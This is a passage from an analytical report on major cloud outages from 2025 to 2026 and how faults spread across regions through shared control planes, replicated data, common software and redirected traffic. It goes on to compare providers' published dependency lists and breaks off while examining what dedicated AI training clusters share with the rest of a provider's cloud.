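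Outside monitoring supports Microsoft's account of a worldwide failure at the edge. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) reports a global problem that lasted several hours. Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) describes the main effect as reduced availability of websites and web applications, with slow loading, errors and trouble signing in to the portal. ThousandEyes, which sells monitoring, and Parametrix both have a commercial interest in publicising such events. Parametrix's end time matches Microsoft's to the minute, so it may have come from Microsoft. Rise Up, a customer whose web platform runs on Azure, provides a more independent start time. It recorded connection problems from 15:46, one minute after the crashes had spread worldwide by Microsoft's account.

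### A week without changes

Customers could not change their Front Door settings for about a week. ConfigShield automatically stopped all changes at 15:43 on 29 October. After the service recovered, Microsoft kept changes blocked while it installed new safeguards. On 31 October a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how long the lock would last (Podlawski, 2025). Microsoft began working through the queued changes on 2 November. Its notices, copied by IsDown (2025), show that it lifted the restrictions one subscription at a time. It removed the last of them on 5 November.

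During the freeze, Front Door delivered traffic normally using its existing settings, but customers could not change their routing rules, lists of origins or firewall rules. On 1 November, for example, the shop could not have added a Front Door rule to block an attack on its website, or a new origin to replace one that had failed. If it managed its DNS records outside Front Door, it could have changed them to send visitors straight to its own servers, but it would then have lost Front Door's firewall.

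AWS made a similar choice during its own outage when it switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation. Only AWS engineers used that automation, so AWS could plan around losing it. Microsoft froze a control plane that customers used themselves, and those customers had no chance to prepare.

After the freeze, a new setting took about 45 minutes to reach every site, compared with 5 to 10 minutes before, because Microsoft had added stages and lengthened the waits between them. The slower rollout gave Microsoft more time to catch a bad change, but it also delayed urgent firewall rules.

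### What Microsoft redesigned

By December 2025, Microsoft had completed its first repairs, which addressed the gaps that the two failures had exposed. It fixed the defects and changed its procedures and tools so that no operation, including maintenance, could bypass ConfigShield. Servers now finish processing a new configuration before they report success, so a fault like the one on 29 October should appear within 10 seconds at each stage. Engineers can also return to any earlier snapshot with one click.

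Microsoft then made the edge servers less vulnerable to a bad configuration that gets past the checks. Worker processes can now continue with their existing settings if the master process crashes. Each server also has a separate process, called Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first and handles no user traffic. If Food Taster crashes, the other processes never receive the configuration. In a drill in January 2026, Microsoft sent out a faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds without affecting customers' traffic.

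To speed up recovery, Microsoft set a target of about 10 minutes for restoring any edge site, or all of them. If one customer's entry is faulty, a server should discard only that entry after a crash, instead of its whole store of translated settings. When a server restarts, it first loads the settings of customers who are usually busy at that site, then loads each of the others when someone visits that customer's website. Recovery time then depends on how many customers are active, not on how many Front Door has. Microsoft first planned to reach the target in March 2026 but later moved the date to April.

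Tenant isolation, which keeps one customer's faults from affecting others, was the largest change and had a target date of June 2026. Microsoft now divides each server's workers into overlapping groups and randomly assigns each customer to a group, separately on every server. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are three servers, each with 20 groups, and each customer belongs to one group per server. The chance that a customer shares a group with a particular faulty customer is 1 in 20 on any one server, but 1 in 8,000 on all three. A new routing system identifies the customer behind each connection and sends the traffic to a healthy group. Every connection passes through this system, so a defect in it could still affect customers in every group.

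Microsoft also built a separate fleet for its own critical services, including the portal and the system for creating support cases. These services can switch between fleets if one fails. According to Tiwari and colleagues' first post, the separate fleet initially ran on day-old settings, so a bad change would have a day to cause problems elsewhere before reaching it. In February 2026 Microsoft simulated the complete loss of Front Door, and its critical services switched away with no effect on their traffic.

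By November 2026, Microsoft had reported on its *azure front door* blog page that all repairs, including tenant isolation, were complete and that changes were again spreading as quickly as before the outages. The evidence that the new design works comes mostly from Microsoft's own drills. A failure of other Azure networking services in September 2026 provides a limited example from real use. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), some gateways that could not fetch their settings restored their connections from locally stored copies after about 30 minutes. However, those copies were sound, whereas on 29 October the fault had entered the saved configuration itself.

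Microsoft's *Mission-critical global HTTP ingress* advises customers with critical websites to consider a second route that does not depend on Front Door. They have to build and test that route in advance, and reproduce Front Door's firewall on it to keep the same protection.

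## Do outages at other times and providers show the same pattern?

Outages at Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have also spread across regions, but not always in the same way. A fault can reach a distant region in at least three ways.

| Route | Why the distant region fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One control plane serves many regions | It needs an answer from another region and doesn't get one | AWS sign-in, October 2025 |
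| One set of data goes everywhere at once | Its own copy receives a harmful entry | Azure Front Door, October 2025 |
| Separate regional systems run the same software or receive the same update | Its own system has the same weakness and meets the same conditions | Azure gateways, September 2026 |

The route matters because a remedy for one route can be useless or harmful for another. Local copies let a region work without querying Northern Virginia, but they can also deliver a bad entry, as happened at Front Door. Copying data more slowly limits the damage from a bad entry but does little if every region already runs the same faulty program.

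Sorting outages by route requires an account of each one's cause, not just a list of affected regions. In February 2026, for example, customers in multiple Azure regions had trouble creating or scaling virtual machines for nearly five hours, according to Microsoft. Any of the three routes could produce those symptoms.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: a blank field copied worldwide

On 12 June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields caused requests to Google Cloud to fail around the world. Google's incident report, copied in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a system called Service Control, which checks that a customer has permission and is within its quota before Google Cloud carries out the customer's request.

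Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads policies from that region's database. But some quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied policy data to every region almost instantly.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to the program. It released the code region by region, a standard precaution against spreading a fault. The code crashed if a value was missing, but the rollout didn't reveal this because the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during that time. Google had also not put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code gradually, starting with internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

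Two weeks later, at 10:45 AM Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Every region had a copy within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, and crashed again.

The outage therefore combined two of the routes. The same software fault had been present in every region for up to two weeks, and copied data triggered it everywhere at once. If the data had stayed in one region, Service Control would have crashed only there.

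Google's engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built an emergency switch for the new code, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first.

Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, Google's large region in Iowa. Many copies of Service Control restarted there at the same time and overloaded the database they all had to read. Programs can avoid such a rush by waiting for a random and increasing time before each retry, but Service Control did not do this properly. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. AWS had a similar problem four months later, when EC2 tried to renew its leases all at once.

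Measurements from outside Google, reported in Parametrix's *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025), support this account. Core services in us-central1 had failure rates close to 100% for 2 hours and 35 minutes. ThousandEyes (2025) explains that the fault prevented Google from authorising requests, so services built on Google Cloud could not get the permissions they needed.

Parametrix found that the Google outage disrupted about 16% of the technology providers it monitors, compared with roughly 30% for the AWS outage. Yet the Google failure was worldwide, while most of the AWS failures stayed in one region. The number of companies disrupted is therefore a poor guide to how far a fault crossed regions, because it also depends on how many companies use the failing service and how long they go without it.

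Google posted its first incident report about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status site. By then the emergency switch had been in place for about 20 minutes. Some customers had no warning from their own monitoring either, since it ran on Google Cloud. The early explanation was vague. *Google Cloud Services experiencing issues impacting GCS products* (matthewnichols, 2025), a notice by a Google community manager, attributed the outage to an incorrect change to "API endpoints" and did not mention quotas or blank fields.

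Google promised to copy global data in stages, leaving enough time to detect errors, even where the business wants the data to be consistent immediately. It also said it would make Service Control "fail open", so that requests can continue when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for a quota check, where the likely result is some excess usage, but a permission check that failed open could give people access they should not have.

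### Cloudflare, February 2026: one dataset, but not every customer

Some customers use Cloudflare's worldwide edge network with their own internet addresses. Cloudflare announces these addresses to other networks, and nobody can reach them if it stops. On 20 February 2026, it mistakenly stopped announcing about 1,100 blocks of these addresses, a quarter of all the blocks customers had brought.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the mistake to a new clean-up job. The job was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty, so Cloudflare's software returned every customer's blocks instead. The job then started deleting them. Any change to this dataset reached Cloudflare's whole network immediately, so a customer whose block disappeared lost it worldwide.

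The fault spread across locations instantly, but it spread across customers slowly because the job worked through the list gradually. An engineer stopped the job after 50 minutes, before it reached most customers. Many customers could restore their own addresses through Cloudflare's website. For about 300 blocks, the job had also removed settings from the edge servers, and engineers needed until 23:03 UTC to restore those settings. Cloudflare says the outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline implies an hour less.

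Cloudflare had written the job to replace a risky manual procedure, as part of a programme to make its changes safer. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points this out, much as the blog did with the safeguards in the AWS outage.

### Azure gateways, September 2026: separate systems, same overload

On 30 September 2026, several Azure networking services had problems in at least 33 regions. Microsoft attributes the problems to control planes that were separate in each region but became overloaded in the same way.

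The services use gateways, which connect customers' networks to Azure or control the traffic between them. Microsoft regularly updates the gateways' operating systems in stages. Before the outage, it had paused the updates for one group of gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short period. Each gateway that restarted had to request its settings from the control plane in its region.

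An earlier software change had already increased the time the control planes needed for each request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control plane can normally answer 100 requests a second and receives 60. If the change cuts its capacity to 70, nobody may notice, because it can still keep up. If restarts then raise demand to 90, which the old software could have handled, a queue forms and keeps growing.

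Customers had intermittent trouble managing their gateways between 20:30 and 02:15 UTC. Some also lost their ExpressRoute connections, which link their own networks to Azure over private lines. These gateways run in pairs so that one can work while the other restarts. But Microsoft's system marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had its settings back, then updated the other. Neither could carry traffic until both fell back on locally stored settings.

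Microsoft paused the updates at 21:45, but the problem continued. Engineers also shifted traffic and tried to add capacity. At 23:55 they linked the overload to the earlier software change, and the outage ended after they reversed it in all the affected regions. Microsoft told customers they could not have avoided the outage. Its remedies include a more gradual restart of paused updates, better health checks by March 2027 and stronger protection against overload by June 2027.

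No region failed because it depended on a response from another region, so the outage belongs with those caused by shared software and updates. It doesn't fit that category perfectly, because updates can only resume across many regions together if some system coordinates them, and that system is itself a kind of shared control plane. Microsoft doesn't describe it. The regions could presumably have worked without it for a while, but they were exposed to the changes it started.

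A failure one day earlier happened in a similar way but stayed in one region. In Sweden Central, Microsoft updated an internal service used by Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The update cleared the service's stored data at the busiest time of day, and requests to the system behind it rose to about 20 times their normal level. Automatic health checks then restarted overloaded servers, which left fewer to handle the requests. Customers had errors and delays for almost six hours. Microsoft had begun this deployment in Sweden Central, whereas the gateway updates resumed in many regions.

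On 27 February 2026, customers got errors from Google's Gemini models for nearly two hours, both through the worldwide address and in several US regions. Google Cloud (2026) attributes the errors to a configuration change to a safety filter that supports all the Gemini models. Customers who had paid for reserved capacity got errors too, because the reservation did not give them a separate filter. This outage is harder to classify because Google doesn't explain whether the filter was one shared system or a set of regional systems that received the same change.

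### Microsoft 365, November 2026: the traffic carried the failure

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 doesn't fit any of the three routes well. It disrupted email, Teams and other office services from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage reached 74 countries.

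The failure was mainly in the data plane, because it occurred in gateway servers, which carry users' traffic to the services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect in a configuration used by Exchange Online, the company's email service. The defect was not in the standard version of Windows.

Microsoft had introduced the defect in July in a fix for another problem. It released the update over several weeks, and the servers then ran normally for more than three months. The defect appeared only under heavy load, when too many processes waited for the same lock and used up the machine's memory and processing power. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker machines, according to The Register's report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect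 Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

Three conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams had moved Teams traffic to the gateways that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service, and traffic in North America reached its daily peak. Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report.

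When servers stopped responding, the system sent their users to healthy ones. That is normally the right response, but here the extra load made the healthy servers more likely to hit the same defect. More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive within two hours. If the total load stays the same, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining one about 16% more work, and losing 80% gives each one five times its original load.

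Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into units in different regions, and the gaps between them should have contained the failure. But they "did not stop the cascading failure", according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Microsoft blamed this on "a separate issue". That phrase explains very little, although the issue is the most important detail for understanding how the outage became global.

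Many places had the same defect, so this was partly a shared software fault. But the software had been everywhere since the summer, and no new data or update triggered the fault. Redirected traffic carried the overload from server to server. This is effectively a fourth route, and it also contributed to the Front Door failure of 9 October 2025, when traffic from crashed sites overloaded neighbouring sites.

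Microsoft had given Teams two gateway systems built differently, so that one software defect should not stop both. The backup worked as intended for Teams, but it added load to the system that Exchange Online depended on.

Recovery was slow because restarted servers failed again as soon as they received traffic. Microsoft could not simply return to the previous version of the software because the update was months old, so engineers spent roughly 15 hours preparing and installing a patch that restored the earlier code.

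Google and Microsoft had both released their faulty code gradually and seen no problems. A staged release can catch only faults that occur under the conditions of the release. Google's fault occurred only with a particular policy and Microsoft's only under an unusual load, so more time at each stage might not have helped.

### Drones, a broken cable and a fire

Physical failures are a useful comparison because the damage starts in a known place. If distant regions also stop working, a shared dependency is a likely reason.

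On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, a data centre research organisation, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

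The strikes took out two of the three availability zones in the UAE region. The distance between zones was chosen to protect against fires and floods, and it offers little protection against an attacker who targets both. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that losing two zones defeated recovery plans that relied on several zones. The third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the damaged zones, according to the AWS notice in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

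Two regions failed in this case because drones damaged sites in both. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, a list for the trade publication CRN, says the outage was not global. This is consistent with AWS's claim that its regions are independent, but it's a fairly weak test, because losing two zones in Northern Virginia, where AWS has global control planes, could have affected other regions very differently.

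Google's London region lost one of its three zones on 20 October 2026. The building normally had two main power supplies, but workers had disconnected one for repairs. At 6:53 AM, an underground cable fault cut off the other. The generators should have started, but their controller detected voltage on the far side of the disconnected supply's open switch and treated that supply as available. A standby controller used the same logic and sensors, so it didn't start them either. The batteries ran out, and the zone lost power at 7:00 AM.

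Google Cloud found no impact outside the London region, but the failure affected the region's other two zones. Customers' workloads moved there all at once and exceeded the available capacity. Control planes meant to serve the whole region also kept sending requests to components in the failed zone and waiting for responses. Regional versions of AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to begin switching to a healthy zone.

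Apigee X, which manages customers' APIs, normally stores three copies of its data in each region, one per zone. For some customers, a scheduling mistake had put two copies in the zone that lost power. The service needs a majority of the copies to work, so it failed for these customers and stayed impaired for 7 hours and 19 minutes, more than an hour longer than the main outage.

The London outage involved two problems also seen between regions, dependence on a remote control plane and overload from redirected traffic, but on a smaller scale. Some effects spread between zones, but the failure did not spread to other regions.

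A fire in Delhi in June 2026 had milder effects over a wider area. It forced Google to shut down networking equipment in a building owned by another company. Google rerouted the traffic, and some customers in Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai had delays and possibly lost data packets until 26 June. The site contained no computing servers, and the effects in Mumbai and Chennai came from a shortage of network capacity.

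### What a list of famous outages leaves out

These cases show that each route exists, but not how common it is. The survey figures in Haranas's list measure the cost of outages, not their causes. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, estimates that high-impact outages cost an average of $1.85 million an hour. Haranas attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. That is a judgement about prominent cases, and none of these categories shows whether a fault crossed regions.

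A fault that reaches many regions is more likely to be noticed, so a collection of famous outages will tend to exaggerate the share that involves shared systems. On 15 July 2026, a cooling failure in one zone of Google's europe-west4 region disrupted several specialised services for 12 hours and 28 minutes, according to Google Cloud's incident list. That was about twice as long as the London outage, but it did not make CRN's top ten. Google's list also includes a failure of 1 hour and 45 minutes in us-west1 in August, which CRN left out too.

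Public lists also miss faults that never reach customers. ConfigShield caught faulty Front Door data on 7 October 2025, and the public would probably never have heard about it if Microsoft's clean-up two days later had gone well. A fair estimate of how often faults cross regions would have to count such near misses as well as local and global failures.

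## Which of these dependencies were documented, and which came as a surprise?

The October 2025 outage exposed several dependencies that AWS had described in a public list almost three years earlier. Others came from defects that AWS had missed, and only those can fairly be called hidden.

### What AWS published in 2022

AWS first published the list on 16 November 2022 in its white paper on fault isolation, according to its *Document revisions* (2022). The analyst firm Gartner warned the same year that Northern Virginia was a weak point in AWS's cloud, according to heise's *AWS introduces DNS emergency system after US-East outages*.

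The *Global services* chapter of the AWS white paper lists 13 services in the commercial partition whose control planes each run in a single region. Ten of these control planes are in Northern Virginia and three are in Oregon.

| Purpose | Services | Control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and accounts | IAM, Organizations, Account Management | Northern Virginia |
| DNS | Route 53 public DNS, Route 53 private DNS | Northern Virginia |
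| Website delivery and protection | CloudFront, its certificates and two versions of its firewall; Shield Advanced | Northern Virginia |
| Networks and redirecting traffic | Network Manager, Global Accelerator, Application Recovery Controller | Oregon |

Some services that run separately in each region also rely on Northern Virginia for particular operations. For the storage service S3, AWS lists 24 such operations that change a bucket's settings, including its access policy, encryption and public-access block (a safeguard against accidentally opening the bucket to the internet). Creating or deleting a bucket also depends on Northern Virginia.

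Suppose the Northern Virginia region fails, and the company with one file in Ireland discovers that its bucket is open to the public. Anyone can still read the file, and the company may be unable to make the bucket private. It could, however, copy the file to a bucket that is already private and delete the original, because copying and deleting are data plane operations.

Some services depend on Northern Virginia indirectly, through DNS. When a customer creates a load balancer in Ireland, AWS also creates a DNS name for it, which requires Route 53's control plane in Northern Virginia. AWS lists 13 services with this dependency, including two that run containers, which package a program with everything it needs. These two are Elastic Kubernetes Service and, when it uses DNS to help programs find each other, Elastic Container Service. AWS warns that the list is incomplete. RDS, its hosted database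 service, is missing from the list but appears further down the page among some common mistakes.

Even AWS's partitions are not completely separate. Every GovCloud account must be linked to an ordinary commercial account, and creating one depends on systems in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Appendix A*. Accounts in the China partition do not have this dependency.

AWS describes all the individual operations on its list as control plane actions, so a workload that needs no changes should keep running without them. That was mostly true in October 2025. The Redshift failure was a surprise by this standard because it stopped everyday queries.

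### Defaults, defects and suppliers

A default setting can create a dependency that a customer never chose. AWS's Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials, launched in 2011 with one worldwide address, and servers in Northern Virginia answered every request. AWS added regional addresses in February 2015. Ten years later, AWS reported that many customers and third-party tools were still using the worldwide address.

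AWS's own tools were part of the reason. Its software kits for Python, PHP, C++ and .NET still used the worldwide address by default, according to AWS's *Updating Amazon Web Services SDK defaults*, which announced a change for 31 July 2025. The safer option evidently had a limited effect while it was not the default.

Employee sign-in has a similar hidden dependency. Even if a company runs IAM Identity Center in Ireland, the service by default uses a general sign-in address in Northern Virginia. To remove the dependency, an administrator has to change a web address in every permission set the company gives its employees.

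A defect can create a dependency that even the provider doesn't know about. The Redshift lookup and the support lockout are examples, and no customer could have learned of them from AWS's list.

Customers also acquire dependencies from their own suppliers. Many companies use an outside identity provider to sign their employees in to AWS. AWS warns that if the provider also runs on AWS, an AWS failure may affect it too, and employees may be unable to sign in. AWS can't publish a list of these dependencies because customers have different suppliers.

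The table below sorts the known effects by why a distant region or customer depended on the failing system, not by what caused the failure. It excludes outages in which separate regional systems merely failed in the same way.

| Effect | Source of the dependency |
|---|---|
| AWS permission changes stopped reaching 16 regions, December 2023 | Documented |
| Google Cloud requests failed worldwide, June 2025 | Documented, in general terms |
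| Websites using Azure Front Door failed worldwide, October 2025 | Documented |
| Azure Portal failed along with Front Door, October 2025 | Documented, through an earlier outage |
| DynamoDB global tables fell behind, October 2025 | Documented |
| Sign-in failed for customers with Identity Center in Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Documented |
| Console sign-in failed through AWS's general address, October 2025 | Default setting |
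| Redshift queries failed in every AWS region, October 2025 | Unnoticed defect |
| AWS customers could not reach their support cases, October 2025 | Unnoticed defect |
| Businesses elsewhere lost apps that ran in Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Customer's supplier |

Some of these placements are debatable. Global tables count as documented because anyone with a copy in Northern Virginia could have expected delays if that region failed. The Azure Portal's dependence on Front Door was public before the October failures because the July 2024 failure had affected both.

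One effect fits none of the four groups. Signing in with an account's root credential also failed outside Northern Virginia in October 2025, but AWS's list does not mention it. AWS's engineers presumably knew how root sign-in worked, so this dependency was hidden mainly from customers.

### What has changed since 2025

In April 2025, six months before the outage, AWS changed how it handles requests to the global STS address. Regions enabled by default, such as Ireland, now answer their own requests, but only if Amazon's own DNS server looks up the address. Requests from servers that use another DNS provider still go to Northern Virginia, as do those from regions that customers must enable themselves. A company using the Ireland region could therefore bring back the old dependency by changing its DNS provider, probably without noticing.

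AWS's guidance has not kept up with these changes. In September 2025, its list of global services still gave Northern Virginia as the default for token requests from AWS's tools. *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a guide by an AWS expert on AWS re:Post, repeats the old information.

The list also described Identity Center as a service that could run in only one region. That changed in February 2026, when customers with an outside identity provider became able to copy it to other regions. On 29 July 2026, AWS (2026) extended the option to customers who keep their employees' identities in Identity Center itself. Administrators still manage the service from its home region, so a company may be unable to grant or remove access while that region is down.

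AWS's Northern Virginia region had connection problems again on 15 November 2026. Within a few minutes, AWS reported that Identity Center sign-in and new account sign-ups were also affected, according to notices copied in outages.live's *AWS* (2026). The account sign-up dependence had been on AWS's list since 2022. These early notices don't show whether customers with copies of Identity Center in other regions could still sign in.

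AWS launched a recovery option for Route 53 in November 2025. *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*, published by AWS, lists only 13 Route 53 operations that customers can use while the service is controlled from Oregon. Twelve only look up information, and the other edits records in an existing zone, which is the collection of DNS records for a domain. Customers cannot create a new zone, and the option does not cover private zones.

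AWS does not say whether it uses this option for the domains where it names customers' load balancers. So customers can't be sure they could create a load balancer in Ireland within an hour of a failure in Northern Virginia.

AWS now recommends bucket names that only one account can use. These could in principle remove another dependency, because if nobody else can take a name, there is less need to check it against a register for the whole partition. But AWS has not made clear whether creating a bucket with such a name still depends on Northern Virginia.

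### What Microsoft and Google publish

Microsoft's *Azure nonregional services*, in the edition for its China cloud, lists 31 services that customers do not deploy in a particular region, including Azure DNS, the Azure Portal, Front Door and the identity service Entra ID. It separates worldwide services from those that serve one geographic area, but does not show where their control planes are or which services rely on one another. A customer could learn from it that the portal and Front Door are both nonregional, but not that the portal ran behind Front Door.

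Microsoft also tells customers of its global services that they do not need to design for the loss of a region, because another region can take over. This guidance did not help on 29 October 2025, because Front Door had not lost a region.

Google Cloud publishes a list of dependencies common to all its services, including identity checks, logging, DNS and the replicated databases that hold permission policies and other global settings. Google also names 11 regions where its global internal services can run or keep copies, and states that none of its internal services is limited to a single region. For more information about dependencies, it refers customers to its sales staff.

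Service Control, the system that crashed in June 2025, is not on the list. A customer could have known that Google's regions shared policy data, but not that a blank field in that data could stop requests everywhere. The usual advice to keep enough servers running still applied. Many products returned errors, but Google reported that the failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure, according to BTW Media.

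AWS's list is the most useful of the three for planning because it names both the region and the operation that may fail. This is partly because AWS has more control planes that run in one place. A list of locations would have given little warning of the 2025 failures at Google and Microsoft, since copied data caused them.

### Finding dependencies without an outage

Customers can start by tracing their own calls in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, which records the type of address that received each token request and the region that handled it. The company in Ireland could search for requests from its server that were handled in Northern Virginia. It would need to search the logs stored in Northern Virginia, because CloudTrail keeps records for the worldwide address there even when a request was handled in Ireland.

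Tracing works best for calls that happen every day, and it won't reveal a step that the company takes only in an emergency. It also gives customers a limited view of what happens inside AWS, so a log search might not have shown why a Redshift query in Ireland depended on Northern Virginia.

Another method, called chaos engineering, is to block a service on purpose and see what stops working. Jason Barto, an AWS solutions architect, recommends it in a talk described on QCon's *Speaker* page, because seemingly independent parts of a system may depend on each other indirectly. The company could cut off a test server in Ireland from addresses in Northern Virginia, then try its usual work.

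Such a test can give a false alarm. When it applies permission rules, AWS labels every request to the worldwide STS address as belonging to Northern Virginia, whichever region handles it. A rule that blocks all requests with this label would also block those that Ireland can handle alone, and the company might look for a dependency it no longer has.

A test can also miss dependencies. Customers cannot block the connections between AWS's systems, so they could not have tested the Redshift lookup this way. Even a test inside AWS has to simulate the right kind of failure. The Support Center would probably have passed a test that blocked the account system but failed one in which that system returned wrong information.

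Recovery drills test the emergency steps themselves. Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages* advises customers to test their plans regularly and not to let critical operations depend on creating a virtual machine or changing a permission. On AWS, for example, a plan may call for an emergency administrator account. If the customer creates the account or adds its permissions during the failure, the plan depends on IAM's control plane in Northern Virginia. AWS recommends setting up the account completely in advance and locking its credentials in a vault.

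Recovery can also depend on a control plane in less obvious ways. AWS's Application Recovery Controller lets customers redirect traffic through switches that run in five regions, so the switches should keep working if any one region fails. But a customer who has not saved the five addresses must get them from the service's control plane in Oregon. A drill would expose this dependence only if the staff had to work without that control plane.

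AWS re:Post's guide recommends drills but gives no figures for how many dependencies they find or miss. The table of known effects has six entries for AWS's October outage. Customers could plausibly have found four of them by reading the documentation, testing their own settings or questioning their suppliers. The other two were defects, and finding them would have required tests by AWS. Six entries from one outage are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the table can't include dependencies that nobody has discovered.

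The length of a drill also matters. Google suggests asking what would happen in outages of 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes, but some dependencies appear only when something expires, as AWS's machine leases and some Redshift clusters' credentials did in October 2025. A 30-minute drill could have ended successfully before either problem appeared.

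## What does a dedicated AI cluster still share with the rest of the cloud?

A dedicated AI cluster and the rest of its provider's cloud usually share sign-in, permissions and the systems that launch servers. If one of these fails, a training job already running may continue for hours, but the customer may be unable to start a new job or replace a broken server. How much a cluster shares depends on what the provider means by "dedicated", which can refer to reserved servers, a reserved building, provider equipment on the customer's own site, or a separate management system.

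### What providers sell as dedicated

Reserved servers are the simplest arrangement. AWS lets customers reserve EC2 servers, and Google rents out large blocks of its TPU chips in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's *TPU Cluster Director overview*, these chips are "physically isolated" and close together in one zone. One reservation can hold up to 9,216 Ironwood chips. The customer can see each machine's health and control the order and pace of maintenance. But only the hardware is isolated. Customers run jobs on the chips through Google Kubernetes Engine, which assigns programs to a cluster's machines and restarts programs that fail. Customers with ordinary servers use the same service.

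Some AI developers have whole data centre buildings to themselves. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) describes seven buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, that AWS uses only for Anthropic's Claude models. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, part of the company's Fairwater family of AI data centres, as fully dedicated to OpenAI.

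Microsoft's own accounts put more emphasis on sharing. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI, Microsoft's AI researchers and its Copilot assistant among the users of the Fairwater network. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that moves work between sites to keep the chips busy. OpenAI could still be using the whole Wisconsin building if the others use the rest of the network.

The Fairwater sites have their own long-distance fibre network, which carries data between chips in different states. Both Microsoft articles stress how closely the sites fit into the wider Azure cloud, but neither explains which systems handle sign-in, permissions or server launches there. Amazon describes Project Rainier as an "EC2 UltraCluster", so its chips belong to the same service that rents out ordinary servers, but Amazon does not name the AWS region that manages them.

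AWS also installs and runs AI servers in customers' own data centres. It launched this product, AWS AI Factories, in December 2025 and markets it for uses that include training frontier models. One site, in Saudi Arabia, is due to have up to 150,000 AI chips. In its launch announcement, AWS (2025) promised "complete separation and operating independence", and Amazon compared an AI Factory to a private AWS region.

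The product's FAQ describes something closer to an extra availability zone. According to AWS, each AI Factory has a parent region and appears beside that region's zones in the customer's account. Staff manage it through the region's ordinary website and addresses, IAM controls access, and only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure. The FAQ is a better guide to the management systems than the launch announcement because it names them. AWS says that Dedicated Local Zones, another product for customers who want their own infrastructure, also use monitoring and management tools that run in a parent region.

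Oracle's Dedicated Region offers more separation, since Oracle says all its systems, including the control plane, are at the customer's site. But Oracle's staff manage the region remotely, so the site must have an internet connection. A customer who puts a firewall on that connection must let Oracle's management traffic through without restriction, and has 72 hours to apply any change to the list of permitted addresses. Oracle also says the required connections must stay active for the region to operate. The customer therefore avoids depending on a distant region's control plane, but still depends on Oracle's remote management.

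*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of a system Google sells for customers' own buildings: a connected version, whose software Google manages, and an "air-gapped" version with no outside connection. Both can run Google's Gemini models. The announcement presents them as a way to run models and AI agents close to private data, and does not mention training a frontier model.

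Google also sells TPU systems directly to customers, including Anthropic, for their own data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Buying the systems could remove the need for Google's cloud control plane, depending on who manages them afterwards.

Specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, mainly rent out servers for AI. Their customers share management systems with one another, but they don't share a control plane with millions of ordinary websites. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Crusoe responsible for the infrastructure and control plane, and customers responsible for their own programs. CoreWeave divides the work similarly. It runs the Kubernetes control plane, supplies the operating system and chip drivers, and replaces failed hardware. Customers choose when to install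 a new driver, but CoreWeave moves them to a newer version when theirs reaches the end of its life.

### A training job, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a model on reserved AWS servers in Ireland. As Microsoft explains in its Fairwater article, each chip processes a slice of the training data and shares its results with the others, and then all the chips update the model together. The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and its progress, so it can resume after a fault.

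The table follows this job through the AWS services it might use. The last column covers the same job in an AI Factory.

| Step | Shared service | Regional or global | What stops if it fails | Not disclosed for an AI Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
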